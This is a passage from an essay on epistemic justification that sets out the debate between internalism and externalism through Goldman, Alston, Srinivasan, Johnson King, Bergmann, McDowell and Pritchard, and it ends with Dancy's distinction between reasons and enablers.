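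Some critics who favour reliabilism also object to Goldman's rules. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, objects to talk of "permission" because it suggests that we can choose what to believe. We cannot choose most of our beliefs, and Alston thinks that permitting someone to hold a belief at a given moment makes no more sense than permitting a certain blood pressure. He would have the rules evaluate beliefs instead. He also objects to a single required success rate. Someone who has watched a colleague for years may be justified in thinking that the colleague's main aim is to run the company, though judgements about motives are wrong far more often than judgements about what we see in front of us. If vision were no more reliable than our judgements about motives, we might well deny that it justified any beliefs.

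### Norman and the dinner guest

Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, is right about where the President is but has no evidence of his own power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument based on him roughly as follows:

1. According to externalists about knowledge, the external conditions that turn a true belief into knowledge are also enough to justify it.
2. According to the same externalists, Norman's belief is knowledge.
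3. So they must say that his belief is justified.
4. But it isn't justified.
5. So externalism about knowledge is mistaken.

Some externalists reject premise 1 because they think a person can know something without being justified in believing it. Alston describes Sam, who finds himself with confident and almost always correct beliefs about the weather in distant places. Alston accepts that Sam knows it is raining in Bombay, since Sam is somehow registering the weather there. But Sam has no grounds for this belief, so Alston denies that he is justified. Alston doesn't call the belief *un*justified either, because he thinks the question of justification arises only when a belief is based on something the person could be aware of.

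Alston's own theory requires such a basis and requires that it be a good indication of the truth. The Norman example doesn't threaten a mixed theory like this, because its defenders can say that he lacks the basis. The example counts only against "pure" externalism, which makes external conditions sufficient for justification on their own. Internalists who use it against externalism in general have shown at most that justification requires something internal.

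Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, defends even the pure view. She compares Norman with Nour, the dinner guest who senses that her host is racist but can't say what gave him away. Her argument is about consistency:

1. Nour's belief is justified.
2. Norman's belief resembles Nour's in every respect that an internalist can treat as relevant, since both result from a reliable sensitivity of which the believer is unaware.
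3. So an internalist can't say that Norman's belief is unjustified.

The obvious reply is that Nour, unlike Norman, has had an experience that supports her belief, because she spent the evening with her host. Srinivasan answers that Nour had no conscious experience of the cues, which she detected subconsciously. She adds that even if Nour had noticed a hesitation or a flicker of the eyes, another guest could have had the same experience with a host who was merely awkward, and that guest would not be justified. This last claim is unlikely to persuade internalists, who will say that the two guests are equally justified, although one of them has a false belief.

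A better reply, from Johnson King's *Radical Internalism* (2020), is that to match Norman, Nour must have no idea that she is sensitive to racism or that such a sensitivity is even possible. The thought that her host is racist must just pop into her head. Johnson King doubts that such a belief is justified, and finds it hard to see why Nour would hold it at all. In a more natural version of the story, Nour has at least a vague sense that people in her position learn to notice hostility. Her belief then seems much better justified, but she also has internal support for it, so neither version shows that reliability alone is enough for justification.

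Srinivasan thinks that our reactions to Nour and Norman differ because Nour lives under what she calls bad ideology, a system of false beliefs that helps to maintain oppression. She suggests that in such cases we care less about whether people are reasonable from their own point of view than about whether they can see through the distortion. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that this is the full explanation. He imagines a host who is not racist but has Asperger's syndrome, which shows only in subtle features of his behaviour. If a guest who reliably picked up on these features also seemed justified, ideology could not explain the difference. Our reactions may differ simply because everyone knows from experience that impressions of other people are often right, while nobody has such experience of clairvoyance.

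Srinivasan and Johnson King also disagree about misleading evidence of the kind that Jones receives from his parents. Srinivasan's Charles, a new fellow of an Oxford college from a working-class background, correctly senses that his colleagues look down on him. The Master of the college, whom he has reason to trust, tells him that he is being oversensitive. Charles dismisses this, and Srinivasan thinks that he remains justified. Johnson King responds with Alice, a white woman who senses that her colleague Liam, a black man, treats her dismissively because she is a woman. Liam tells her that people often see him as aggressive because of racial stereotypes, and reminds her of times when he has been especially gracious. Even if Alice is detecting real sexism, it seems wrong for her to dismiss his explanation, and if she does, her belief doesn't seem well justified. Our reaction to Charles may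 therefore depend on assuming that he has some grounds for discounting what the Master says. Most externalists agree that strong misleading evidence can remove a justification, so these examples, like the case of Norman, matter mainly to the pure view.

### The deceived thinker

Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised a more general problem in 1983. They imagined someone whose mental life is just like ours but whom a powerful demon deceives about everything. She seems to see trees, remember breakfast and read timetables, and nearly all her beliefs about the world are false. The argument runs:

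1. The deceived thinker is as justified in her beliefs as we are in ours.
2. According to externalist theories, justification requires some external condition that she fails to meet.
3. So these theories wrongly imply that she isn't justified.

A theory that requires both reliability and some internal condition has the same problem as one that requires only reliability, because the deceived thinker meets every internal condition that we meet. Whatever external condition an externalist proposes, we can try to imagine a mental duplicate of ours whom the demon prevents from meeting it. If such duplicates are *always* as justified as we are, internalism is true, so the case threatens every externalist view. But one example can't show that they always are.

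One reply is to measure reliability outside the demon's world. Goldman had already discussed the reverse problem in 1979. If a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, wishful thinking is reliable, but most people would hesitate to say it justifies beliefs. Goldman considered ignoring environments that someone has manipulated, or asking only whether a process is reliable in *our* world. But a benevolent demon could be about to start granting wishes in our world too. He eventually suggested that our judgements about justification are explained by which processes we *believe* to be reliable.

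The 1986 book turned this into a definition. A system of rules is right in any world if it leads to enough true beliefs in "normal" worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so the deceived thinker's perceptual beliefs are justified. This version may also handle the cases of Norman and Nour, since noticing subtle cues fits our general beliefs about the world and clairvoyance does not.

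Alston objects that the definition is chauvinistic. He imagines people with an innate tendency to form beliefs from spontaneous fantasies, in a world where a kindly god ensures these beliefs are mostly true. Their method is unreliable in normal worlds, so their beliefs are unjustified according to the definition. Alston thinks this is plainly wrong if reliability is what matters.

The definition also loses much of what made reliabilism attractive. If normal worlds set the standard for everyone, and the rules mention only internal states, two people who are alike internally will always be equally justified. The theory then counts as internalist, although it still explains the rules in terms of reliability. Nearly all of the deceived thinker's justified beliefs are false, so justification no longer makes a belief likely to be true in the believer's own world. Goldman changed his mind in 1988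 and distinguished two kinds of justification. The deceived thinker has the "weak" kind, but not the "strong" kind, which requires a process that is reliable in worlds close to her own.

Other externalists deny premise 1 because they distinguish being justified from being rational. On their view, the deceived thinker is rational because she responds sensibly to how things appear, but her beliefs lack the connection with the world that justification requires. Kent Bach and Mylan Engel similarly distinguish evaluating a believer from evaluating a belief, because a careful person can end up with a bad belief in difficult circumstances. Cohen rejected the distinction between justification and rationality in 1984, arguing that "reasonable" and "rational" are virtual synonyms for "justified". He allowed that reliabilists may use the words differently, but said that rationality is the notion epistemologists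 have been interested in.

Srinivasan uses an example to show that the distinction is not just verbal. Radha lives in rural India, and her husband regularly beats her. Everyone she knows tells her that a wife who is beaten must have deserved it, and after careful reflection she agrees. Like the demon's victim, Radha believes what her evidence supports, and the people she respects share her belief. Srinivasan thinks that we can't blame Radha for the belief, but that it is surely not justified. If so, a belief can be blameless and reasonable from the believer's perspective without being justified, and we should reconsider what we say about the demon's victim.

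Johnson King denies that Radha's case is like the deceived thinker's. We want to call the deceived thinker justified because she can't tell her situation from that of someone who sees real trees. But no possible woman in a situation just like Radha's deserves to be beaten, because what people deserve depends on the other facts about them, and those would be the same. Johnson King also allows that Radha may be somewhat justified if she is really doing her best to find out the truth. Srinivasan thinks the internalist's best hope is to argue that examples like hers are too politically charged for our reactions to be reliable. Calling Radha "justified" in thinking she deserves her beatings can sound like taking her husband's side, which may partly explain our reluctance to say it.

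A third group of externalists denies that the two thinkers have equal reasons. They argue that someone who sees a tree is in contact with the tree itself, which gives her a better reason than any hallucination could. Williamson reaches a similar result by identifying a person's evidence with what she knows. You know that you have hands, so this fact is part of your evidence. A brain in a vat can't know that it has hands, so it has less evidence than you do, though it can't tell that anything is missing.

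This reply keeps the idea that justification depends on evidence, but makes the evidence external. Internalists can answer that evidence consists of mental states such as experiences, which the two thinkers share. Or they can allow false propositions as evidence, so that both thinkers' evidence includes the proposition that they have hands. The second option is awkward, because a person's evidence could then contradict itself and so logically imply everything. But externalists of this kind also face a problem, because the brain in the vat isn't careless or wishful, and its beliefs are plainly better than those of another envatted brain that believes whatever it likes. Most of them accept this, and say that the first brain is rational or has an excuse. Their reply then depends, like the previous one, on an important difference between being rational or excused and being justified.

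### Forgotten evidence

For a case that puts internalists on the defensive, Goldman turned to memory. His argument about Sally, who has forgotten where she read that broccoli is healthy, is roughly this:

1. If Sally read it in the *New York Times*, her belief is still justified.
2. Whatever in her present state of mind might justify the belief is also there if she read it in the unreliable *National Inquirer*.
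3. But if she read it in the *Inquirer*, her belief isn't justified.
4. So justification depends on more than a person's present state of mind.

Reliabilism implies these verdicts without adjustment. Memory is conditionally reliable, so it preserves the justification of a belief that was justified at the start but can't justify one that wasn't. Goldman therefore calls his theory "historical", in contrast to "current time-slice" theories, on which justification depends only on what is true of the believer at the time.

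Feldman and Conee deny premise 3, partly because they think Sally lost a reason for doubt when she forgot the *Inquirer*. They find the same justification in both versions: she may remember the claim vividly and feel confident about it, she has probably heard many times that vegetables are good for people, and she knows that her memory is generally accurate. They doubt that her belief would be justified if she had none of this, even if it came from the *Times*.

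Goldman defended premise 3 by arguing that Sally surely doesn't *know* that broccoli is healthy if her only source was the *Inquirer*. He concluded that her belief lacks the sort of justification that carries a true belief a good distance towards knowledge. Feldman and Conee reply that a belief can come a good distance towards knowledge and still fall short. They compare Sally's case with that of Smith and the Ford. Sally reasonably but wrongly thinks that she learned about broccoli from a trustworthy source, and she is right about broccoli by luck.

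This reply blocks the inference from knowledge, but some people will still feel that Sally can't improve a bad belief by forgetting how she got it. Goldman's 1979 paper contains a possible compromise. He discusses someone who reasons impeccably from unjustified beliefs, and admits that this person's conclusion is in a sense justified, because he did as well as anyone could expect given where he started. Sally seems justified in the same sense. Goldman's only objection to this kind of justification was that it is less closely related to knowledge, and an internalist who has already separated justification from knowledge needn't mind that.

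Even if premise 3 is true, the argument refutes only internalists who limit the relevant internal facts to the present. Some, including BonJour, have questioned this limit. Sally had reason to distrust the *Inquirer* when she read it, so her *past* states of mind differ between the two versions, and an internalist who counts them can accept Goldman's verdicts. To exclude this answer, we would have to make her past experiences match too, for instance by supposing that she read a perfect forgery of the *Times*. But then her belief is much less obviously unjustified in the first place, since she is in the same position as the traveller who reads an old timetable with no sign that it is out of date.

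## Alston's internalist externalism and other mixed views

William Alston's theory is that to be justified in believing something is to base the belief on an adequate ground. In 1988 he called it his "own private blend" of internalism and externalism. It is internalist in requiring a ground and externalist in requiring that the ground be adequate. The theory rules out the belief of Norman the clairvoyant, who is reliable but has no ground for what he believes. It also rules out the belief of someone who expects to get rich today because of a horoscope, since that ground is a poor guide to the truth.

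### Basing and grounds

The ground of a belief is what the person bases it on. A man believes that it rained last night because he believes that the streets are wet, and he believes that because of how they look. Basing therefore seems to be some kind of causal dependence, but not every kind, since his belief also depends causally on the state of his brain and he doesn't base it on that.

The difference is easy to state when someone reasons explicitly, because the thought that the evidence supports the conclusion then guides the reasoning. Often there is no such thought, as when a small child believes that the kitten is sick because it isn't running around as usual. The child probably has no opinion about what supports what. Alston suggests that in all these cases the process that forms the belief *takes account* of the ground. The man's belief about the streets is sensitive to how they look,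 so he would have believed something else if they had looked dry. This is only a suggestion, and Alston thinks that nobody has yet given an adequate general account of basing. He also considers only the ground on which a person first forms a belief, so the theory as he states it doesn't cover Sally, who has forgotten where she read about broccoli.

For Alston, grounds are always beliefs or experiences. In ordinary speech, though, someone would cite the fact that the streets are wet as their reason, not their belief that they are. Alston thinks the theory could be set up either way.

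Marshall Swain raised a difficulty when Alston presented the paper at a conference in 1986. Suppose that Smith and Jones both believe that either Ann is at home, or Ann and Bob are both at home. It follows that Ann is at home, and both men draw this conclusion. Jones draws it because he sees that it follows, while Smith draws it because he has the bad habit of inferring the first half of any "either-or" statement. They have the same evidence, but only Jones seems justified.

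Alston adds a case about perception in which two people, A and B, have exactly the same visual experience of a dog and both come to believe that there is a collie in the room. A recognises the dog by features that only collies have, while B would take any fairly large dog for a collie. Again, only A seems justified.

Alston replies that the ground consists only of those features of the experience that the person takes account of in forming the belief. A's ground is that the dog looks distinctively like a collie, and B's is that it looks like a largish dog. Most largish dogs aren't collies, so B's ground is inadequate. This gives the right verdict, but it makes the internalist part of the theory less internalist than it first appears. What B takes account of depends on how he would have reacted to a Labrador, and he may not be able to discover that by reflecting on his experience. Alston acknowledges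 in a note that he has used features of the process of belief formation to pick out the ground, a point he credits to Kornblith and Goldman.

### Adequate grounds

Alston thinks that the basic aim of believing is to believe what is true and not what is false. So a ground is adequate if, given that ground, the belief is very likely to be true. This probability is *objective*. It depends on whether the ground is in fact a reliable sign that the belief is true in the situations where, as Alston puts it, "we typically find ourselves". It doesn't depend on how likely the person thinks the belief is to be true, or on how well the ground would seem to support it on careful reflection. Alston has in mind a tendency that results from the laws of nature, though he admits he knows of no adequate account of this kind of probability.

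When the ground is itself a belief, it must be justified too. Suppose that a woman believes that her neighbour is having a party because she believes that there are a lot of cars around his house. Her belief about the party isn't justified if she merely imagined the cars, however well cars indicate parties. So there are two steps at which she can go wrong. Let us say that a justified belief about the cars has a 0.9 chance of being true, and that when there are a lot of cars, there is a 0.9 chance of a party. If how she came to believe in the cars makes no further difference, the chance that there are cars *and* a party is:

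0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

There could also be a party without the cars, so the total chance of a party may be slightly higher. With a third step of the same kind, the figure falls to about 0.73, and with a seventh it is below one half. Alston assumes that the probability doesn't fall too much. That is reasonable for the woman and her neighbour, but a theory that requires a highly probable conclusion has to be much stricter about the steps in a long argument.

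In the timetable case, both travellers have the same ground because both take account of the figure 9.15 printed beside the name of their destination. If posted timetables are mostly right in the situations people typically find themselves in, that ground is adequate and both travellers are justified. In a country where railways seldom replaced outdated timetables, neither traveller would be justified.

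Goldman's reliabilism gave the same verdicts, and the problem of how broadly to describe the case comes up again here. Alston's account of grounds determines which features of the timetable matter, but not which situations to count. His phrase about the situations "we" typically find ourselves in also leaves the deceived thinker's case undecided, since her experiences are a good guide in our situations but a bad one in hers.

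### What has to be accessible

Because a ground is a mental state, the theory is internalist in a weak sense. Stronger forms of internalism require the person to be aware of the ground, or at least able to become aware of it.

Alston argues that requiring actual awareness of whatever justifies a belief leads to a regress. Suppose that some condition C is enough to justify a belief. If the person must also be aware of C, then C isn't enough, and we need a further condition, C₁, which is C plus awareness of C. But the person must then be aware of C₁ too, which gives us C₂, and so on, so we can never finish stating a condition that is enough. Paul Moser had tried to avoid this by treating awareness as a restriction on what can justify a belief, not as part of what justifies it. Alston calls this an evasion, because anything a belief needs to be justified is part of what is enough to justify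 it.

The argument works against anyone who requires awareness of *everything* that justification depends on. Someone could instead require awareness of the ground without requiring awareness of that awareness. Alston can hardly object to this structure, since he requires access to the ground but not to the fact that it is accessible. But the view faces a more ordinary objection, that we are conscious of very little of what we know.

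Alston requires that the ground of a justified belief be the sort of thing that people can normally notice fairly directly by reflecting. He defends this requirement with the example of someone whose beliefs about the future of the stock market are always correct but seem to pop out of nowhere. He thinks most of us would refuse to call these beliefs justified, because the person has no way of finding out what is responsible for their justification.

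Alston doesn't think he can prove the requirement from other parts of the concept of justification, but he offers an explanation of how it got there. People challenge one another's beliefs and respond to these challenges. If nobody in a community ever did this, or reflected critically on their own beliefs, nobody there would care whether a belief was justified. Our concept of justification grew out of this practice and became the concept of what someone would have to cite to answer a challenge successfully. People can cite only what they can find out, so the concept came to require access.

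For Alston, a belief can be justified even if nobody has defended it or could. We have countless justified beliefs about what we see and remember that nobody has questioned, and many people lack the verbal skill to defend theirs. He therefore requires only that the *kind* of ground be accessible. A repressed belief can still be a ground, because people can normally find out what they believe. Evidence that came and went too quickly for the person to store it can also be a ground.

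This makes the theory more realistic, but some verdicts now depend on how we sort grounds into kinds. Nour, who senses that her host is racist, has picked up cues that she can't identify. Her ground belongs to a kind that people can normally notice if it is a perceptual impression of how he behaved, but not if it is a cue that she registered subconsciously. Alston's example of recognising an acquaintance by features one can't specify suggests that he would accept Nour's impression as a ground, provided that it was an experience.

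Another internalist element of the theory is that an adequate ground gives only *prima facie* justification, which other things the person knows or justifiably believes can override. Suppose a porter tells the traveller that the railway brought out a new timetable yesterday. What the traveller read on the wall is still the same kind of evidence, but combined with what the porter said, it no longer makes a 9.15 train probable. He loses his justification even if the porter is mistaken and the old time still holds. The overriding belief need not be easy to access either, since the access rule applies only to grounds.

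A notice about the change doesn't override anything if the traveller hasn't read it, because it hasn't entered his stock of knowledge and justified belief. Alston's theory therefore seems to conflict with Gibbons's view of the man who overlooks the note on his refrigerator. If remembering last night's cream cheese is normally a good enough sign that there is some this morning, then on Alston's theory the man's belief that he will have an omelette is justified, even if the note is large.

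### Why adequacy need not be accessible

So far Alston has discussed access to the ground. A person might also have access to the fact that the ground is adequate, and many internalists think that this matters more. Alston considers five conditions that they might propose. These three are supposed to be *necessary* for a justified belief:

- (I) The person knows, or is justified in believing, that the ground is adequate.
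- (II) The person can fairly readily, by reflection, come to have a justified belief that the ground is adequate.
- (III) The person has adequate grounds for judging that the ground is adequate, whether or not he or she is able to make that judgement.

The other two are supposed to be *sufficient*, so that the ground wouldn't actually have to be adequate:

- (IV) The person bases the belief on an accessible ground that he or she is justified in supposing to be adequate.
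- (V) The person bases the belief on an accessible ground, and can fairly readily come to have a justified belief that it is adequate.

Condition (I) leads to another regress. To be justified in believing that the train leaves at 9.15, the traveller would have to be justified in believing that the timetable is an adequate ground. To be justified in that belief, he would have to be justified in believing that its ground is adequate, and so on without end. Nobody has infinitely many beliefs of this kind, so nobody would be justified in believing anything.

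Condition (II) avoids this, because it requires only that people be *able* to form a further belief at each level, and Alston concedes that this may be possible. He rejects the condition because too few people meet it. Small children and many adults have never considered whether a ground is adequate, but they are often justified in believing what they see. Even people who raise the question may not be able to answer it. When we believe an expert, we usually recognise signs of competence that we have learned to look for, and these signs are reliable. But very few of us could think of enough evidence to show that this particular expert deserves our trust. On condition (II), we would therefore rarely be justified in believing experts.

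Condition (III) requires only that the person *have* the evidence, so even someone who lacks the concept of adequacy might meet it. Alston doubts that he meets it himself. He believes there is a maple tree near his study window because of how things look. To have adequate evidence that this is a good ground, he would need a large store of remembered observations showing that experiences like this one normally go with trees. Experience no doubt strengthens our tendency to trust our senses, but he thinks that is different from storing evidence that we should trust them. Weakening the three conditions so that they need only hold *normally* doesn't help, since he thinks people normally fail them.

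An internalist may find these standards too high. Someone who has relied on his eyesight to avoid obstacles for forty years seems to have quite good evidence that it can be trusted, even if he can recall few of the occasions. Alston expects more because he thinks that a belief about adequacy, like any other belief, is justified only if its ground makes it objectively likely to be true. His point about children doesn't depend on this requirement and is harder to answer.

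Conditions (IV) and (V) raise the question of whether being justified in *supposing* a ground adequate can replace its being adequate. Alston argues that this depends on what "justified" means in condition (IV):

1. If it means what Alston means by it, the supposition that the ground is adequate is itself likely to be true. Say that it has a 0.9 chance of being true, and that an adequate ground gives a belief a 0.9 chance of being true. The belief then has a chance of at least 0.81. But the internalist has only moved the external requirement up a level, and has weakened it slightly for no good reason.
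2. If it means something that has no connection with truth, people can be justified in supposing that a hopeless ground is adequate. For example, someone whose whole village trusts horoscopes might be justified in this sense in relying on them. The resulting belief needn't be at all likely to be true, so condition (IV) isn't sufficient.

Condition (V) is weaker than (IV), so it isn't sufficient either.

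The second step assumes that justified beliefs must be likely to be true. Internalists who think the deceived thinker is justified already deny this, so the argument does not work against them. It is effective against someone who, like BonJour in 1985, agrees that justification must lead us towards the truth but wants to explain justification entirely from within the person's perspective.

Alston concludes that the ground only has to be a good enough sign of the truth. The person needn't know or believe anything about whether it is. He calls any justified beliefs we do have about the adequacy of our grounds "icing on the cake".

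### Whether the compromise is stable

Alston requires access to grounds because we have to be able to answer challenges. But challenges rarely end once someone has stated his ground. If the traveller cites the timetable as his ground for believing that the train leaves at 9.15, it is normal to ask why he trusts the timetable. The practice of answering challenges therefore seems to be as good a reason for requiring access to the adequacy of grounds as for requiring access to the grounds themselves.

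Moore (1991), in *Reason Dethroned; Knowledge Regained*, develops an objection of this kind from Alston's own example. Suppose a man believes that it rained last night because the streets are wet, and can say so if asked, but has no idea that wet streets are a sign of rain. His belief meets Alston's conditions. Moore argues that meeting them gives the man almost none of the usual benefits of justification. It gives him no reason to be more confident and doesn't help him acquire further justified beliefs. If someone doubts him, he can mention the streets but can't explain why they matter.

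Moore's alternative, "bilevel reliabilism", adds to ordinary reliabilism the condition that the person must know how she came to hold the belief and that this way of forming beliefs is reliable. This resembles Alston's condition (I), but it doesn't cause a regress, because the further knowledge only has to come from a reliable process and so doesn't require a third level of beliefs about the second. Alston's regress therefore shows only that we can't impose the *same* requirement at every level. The drawback of Moore's theory is that small children and animals, who have no beliefs about how they form beliefs, know nothing. Moore thinks there are reasons to accept this, but grants that they may be inconclusive and that the result may be a standoff with pure externalism.

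Alston can reply that his explanation implied only that justification depends on the sort of thing people can normally cite, not that they must be able to answer every challenge. He has argued that people can't normally cite evidence of adequacy. This is plausible when someone sees a maple tree, but much less plausible when someone relies on a station timetable, since almost anyone can say why station timetables are usually right. His explanation may therefore support requiring access to adequacy for only some beliefs, which would be a less tidy theory than his.

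Michael Bergmann's argument against internalism also bears on the compromise. According to *A Dilemma for Internalism*, internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the person is aware, or able to be aware, of something that contributes to its justification. If this awareness involves thinking of the thing *as* contributing to the justification, there is a vicious regress, much like the one Alston found in condition (I). If it doesn't, internalism falls to a well-known objection to externalism. Hasan (2011), in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism*, takes this to be the objection that, from the person's own perspective, it would be an accident if the belief were true.

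Alston requires only the less demanding kind of access. Suppose that Norman feels a distinctive tingle whenever his clairvoyance is working, and forms his belief about the President in response to it. He can notice the tingle by reflection, and it is in fact an excellent sign that the belief is true. So Alston's theory seems to imply that Norman is now justified, provided that nothing he knows overrides the belief. But Norman still has no idea why a tingle should have anything to do with the President. Anyone who thought he lacked justification because, from his point of view, his belief was true only by accident will still think so.

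Alston could answer that every small child who sees a tree is in the same position as Norman with the tingle. The child has an experience, forms a belief in response, and has no idea why the experience should indicate that the belief is true. This is a good reason not to demand more than Alston does. But it also means he can't defend access to grounds by saying that justification must make sense from the person's own perspective. He has to rely on the practice of answering challenges, and we have seen that this practice doesn't clearly support requiring access to grounds without also requiring access to their adequacy. The theory is consistent, but the reasons for its internalist half are weaker than the reasons many internalists would give.

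Alston's theory is externalist on the supervenience definition, because adequacy can vary while the mind stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "external" just means "not internal", no theory can be both internalist and externalist. BonJour's definition, which Feldman and Conee quote, also makes Alston's theory externalist, because it counts a theory as internalist only if *all* the factors needed for justification are accessible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alston as an externalist who thinks that even our most basic beliefs may need reasons, but understands reasons in an externalist way.

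Alston's label is still useful because it separates the question of what can be a ground from the question of what makes a ground adequate. He thinks some prominent attacks on externalism seem convincing only because they confuse the two. The case of Norman, for instance, bears only on the first question. If the questions are separate, adequacy might be a condition that has to hold for the ground to be a reason, rather than a further reason for the belief.

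### Sosa, Bergmann and McDowell

Other philosophers have combined internal and external conditions in different ways. Ernest Sosa bases his theory on intellectual virtues, which are abilities such as good eyesight, a good memory and sound reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many theories of this kind require both reliability and a further condition of virtue, which seems to involve some of the subjective factors that internalists care about. A belief is then good because it came from a reliable source that was also one of the person's own abilities. This internal condition differs from Alston's, which concerns what the person had to go on.

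Bergmann argues that internalists have no good way to require awareness, and he doesn't require it himself. Fumerton's *Justification Without Awareness*, a review of Bergmann's 2006 book of the same name, sets out the resulting theory. A belief is justified if the person doesn't take it to be defeated and it comes from faculties that are working properly, aim at truth, and are reliable in the environment for which they were "designed", whether by God or by natural selection. The faculties needn't be reliable in the person's *present* environment, so a demon's victim whose faculties developed in a normal world can be justified, though Fumerton notes that a victim whom the demon designed for error can't be.

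Bergmann's one internal condition is stricter than Alston's rule about overriding beliefs. If a traveller suspects, for no good reason, that the timetable is a hoax, and takes this to defeat his belief about the train, that belief is no longer justified on Bergmann's theory, but it still is on Alston's, because an unjustified suspicion can't override anything. Fumerton sides with Alston on this point, asking why an unjustified belief should be able to destroy justification when it can't provide any.

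Fumerton also thinks that an internalist can escape Bergmann's dilemma. On his view, a basic belief is justified when the person is directly acquainted with the fact that makes it true, with the thought itself, and with the correspondence between them. Acquaintance isn't a belief, so it needs no justification and there is no regress. Yet it gives her much more assurance than she would have if her belief merely had the right cause. But few beliefs seem to qualify. A person may be acquainted in this way with her own headache, but not with the departure of a train whose time she reads on a timetable. Fumerton's objection to externalism applies more widely. If a person can't discover that a condition holds, its holding gives her no more assurance that her belief is true, and he thinks that justification can't consist in such a condition. Alston's adequacy is sometimes a condition of this kind.

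In *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* (2011), reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John McDowell argues that the warrant a perceptual state provides can guarantee that a belief is true. If a woman sees that there is a tree in front of her, there is one, so she couldn't have that reason for her belief if the belief were false. On Alston's theory, she could have the same ground if she were hallucinating the tree, and whether that ground is adequate is a separate matter.

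In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) defends what he calls a "fully internalist epistemology of observation". Following Wilfrid Sellars, he holds that to say someone knows something is to place her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. An animal that runs from a predator responds to what is in fact a reason to run, but it can't step back and ask whether it should respond this way. In the primary sense, only creatures that can do this are in the space of reasons. So McDowell asks more of the thinker than Alston, for whom it is enough that a child's belief that the kitten is sick is sensitive to how the kitten behaves.

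Duncan Pritchard has developed a version of epistemological disjunctivism. *An Explanatory Challenge for Epistemological Disjunctivism* explains it with the example of John, who sees a copy of McDowell's book *Mind and World* on a table. According to Pritchard, John's reason for believing that the book is there is that he *sees* that it is, and he can know by reflection alone that he has this reason. If the book were a convincing fake, he would have a different and worse reason. Pritchard thinks this view combines the accessible reasons internalists want with the connection to truth externalists want.

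The paper's challenge concerns how both claims can be true. John can't tell by reflection whether he is looking at the real book or a fake. But if he can know his reasons by reflection, and they differ between the two cases, it seems that he should be able to tell. One answer is to weaken the claim about access. When John sees the real book, he can know by reflection that he does, but when he is looking at a fake, he can't know by reflection that he lacks this reason. This avoids the contradiction. However, if John reflects just as carefully in front of a fake, he will reach the same conclusion about his reasons and be wrong, and internalists wanted access partly to avoid differences that the person can't detect.

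The view also counts as externalist if we compare people who are alike in every mental respect that doesn't depend on the world around them, since only one of the two Johns has the better reason. It helps the travellers very little. Each of them sees that the timetable lists a train at 9.15, and this perception guarantees that the train is listed but not that it exists. Their belief that there is such a train must still rest on a ground that could mislead them.

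### Giving up "justification"

Alston eventually decided that he had been asking the wrong question. *Epistemic Desiderata* (Alston 1993) lists the main conditions that philosophers have thought necessary for justification, including basing the belief on a good ground, having a ground that makes the belief likely to be true, having access to the ground, knowing that it is adequate, and holding a coherent system of beliefs. Alston observes that nobody denies that each of these is good. For example, a man's wife has told him that she will be out most of the day. He has forgotten this for the moment, but infers from the beautiful spring weather that she is out. Philosophers disagree about whether his belief is justified, but they agree that he has a good reason that he isn't using, and that it would be better if he used it.

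Alston thinks that the long dispute over justification isn't about anything definite. He admits that a long dispute can have a definite subject, but he doubts that this one does because of where the word "justified" comes from. Epistemologists borrowed it from talk about voluntary action, where, for example, a person is justified in charging someone for damage to his sidewalk if the relevant rules permit it. He thinks that this sense doesn't fit beliefs, since we can't choose them. Some philosophers have since used the word mainly for beliefs that have adequate grounds, some for beliefs that appear true given the available evidence, and others for beliefs that are likely to be true. Alston doubts that these uses have enough in common to describe a single thing.

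In *Beyond "Justification"* (2005), Alston concludes that it is "thoroughly misguided" to suppose that "justified" picks out an objective feature of beliefs that is of central importance. Feldman's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies two reasons for this conclusion. First, there is no neutral account of justification that would let us decide between the theories. Second, the two sides agree on too few examples of justified belief to test the theories against them. On this view, we should stop asking whether Norman is justified and say instead that his belief has some good features and lacks others.

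Feldman wonders whether the same argument would abolish most of the subjects that philosophers disagree about. He also doubts that Alston's later views allow Alston to stay out of the dispute about Norman. In the book, Alston argues that basing a belief on adequate grounds and forming it by a reliable process are the same thing, once we describe grounds and processes precisely enough. If so, people who disagree about Norman can't just be emphasising different good features, one side grounds and the other reliability, because on Alston's account these features always go together.

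Matthew Chrisman (2007), in *Review of William P Alston's Beyond justification*, describes how Alston ranks the good features of beliefs by importance. Truth comes first, followed by features that make a belief likely to be true, such as adequate grounds and reliability. Access to the adequacy of one's grounds and the ability to defend a belief come next, because their connection with truth is less direct. Below them are features of whole systems of belief, such as coherence and explanatory power. Alston gives no place to the idea that a belief is good because the person is permitted to hold it. He therefore keeps most of his 1988 theory, but as an account of what makes a belief good rather than justified.

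Chrisman objects to Alston's ranking. Alston puts truth first because he thinks it is the basic goal of thinking about the world. Someone else might say the goal is knowledge, so being able to answer legitimate challenges matters more than reliability. A third person might choose understanding, and prefer a coherent picture of the world to unconnected truths. If persistent disagreement about justification is a reason to think there is no single thing to disagree about, persistent disagreement about the goal of thinking should be too. Alston would then have no neutral reason to rank the adequacy of a ground above the person's access to it.

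## The difference between a reason and an enabler

Alston requires that a ground be adequate, but its adequacy may be a condition for the ground to be a reason at all, rather than a second reason for the belief. Jonathan Dancy drew this kind of distinction for actions in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), and he thinks it holds for beliefs too.

### Dancy's terms

Dancy starts from the idea of favouring. To favour an action is to count in favour of doing it, and whatever does this is a reason for the action. Other facts can affect what favours an action without favouring it themselves. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by Selim Berker, lists the roles that Dancy distinguishes:

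- A *favourer* is a fact that is a reason for an action, and a *disfavourer* is a reason against it.
- An *enabler* makes it the case that another fact is a reason.
- A *disabler* makes it the case that another fact is not a reason.
- An *intensifier* strengthens the reason that another fact provides, and an *attenuator* weakens it.

Suppose a woman is in trouble and the only other person around is a man. Her trouble is his reason to help. The fact that nobody else is around may be an intensifier, since it makes her trouble a stronger reason for him to help but would give him no reason to act if she were fine.

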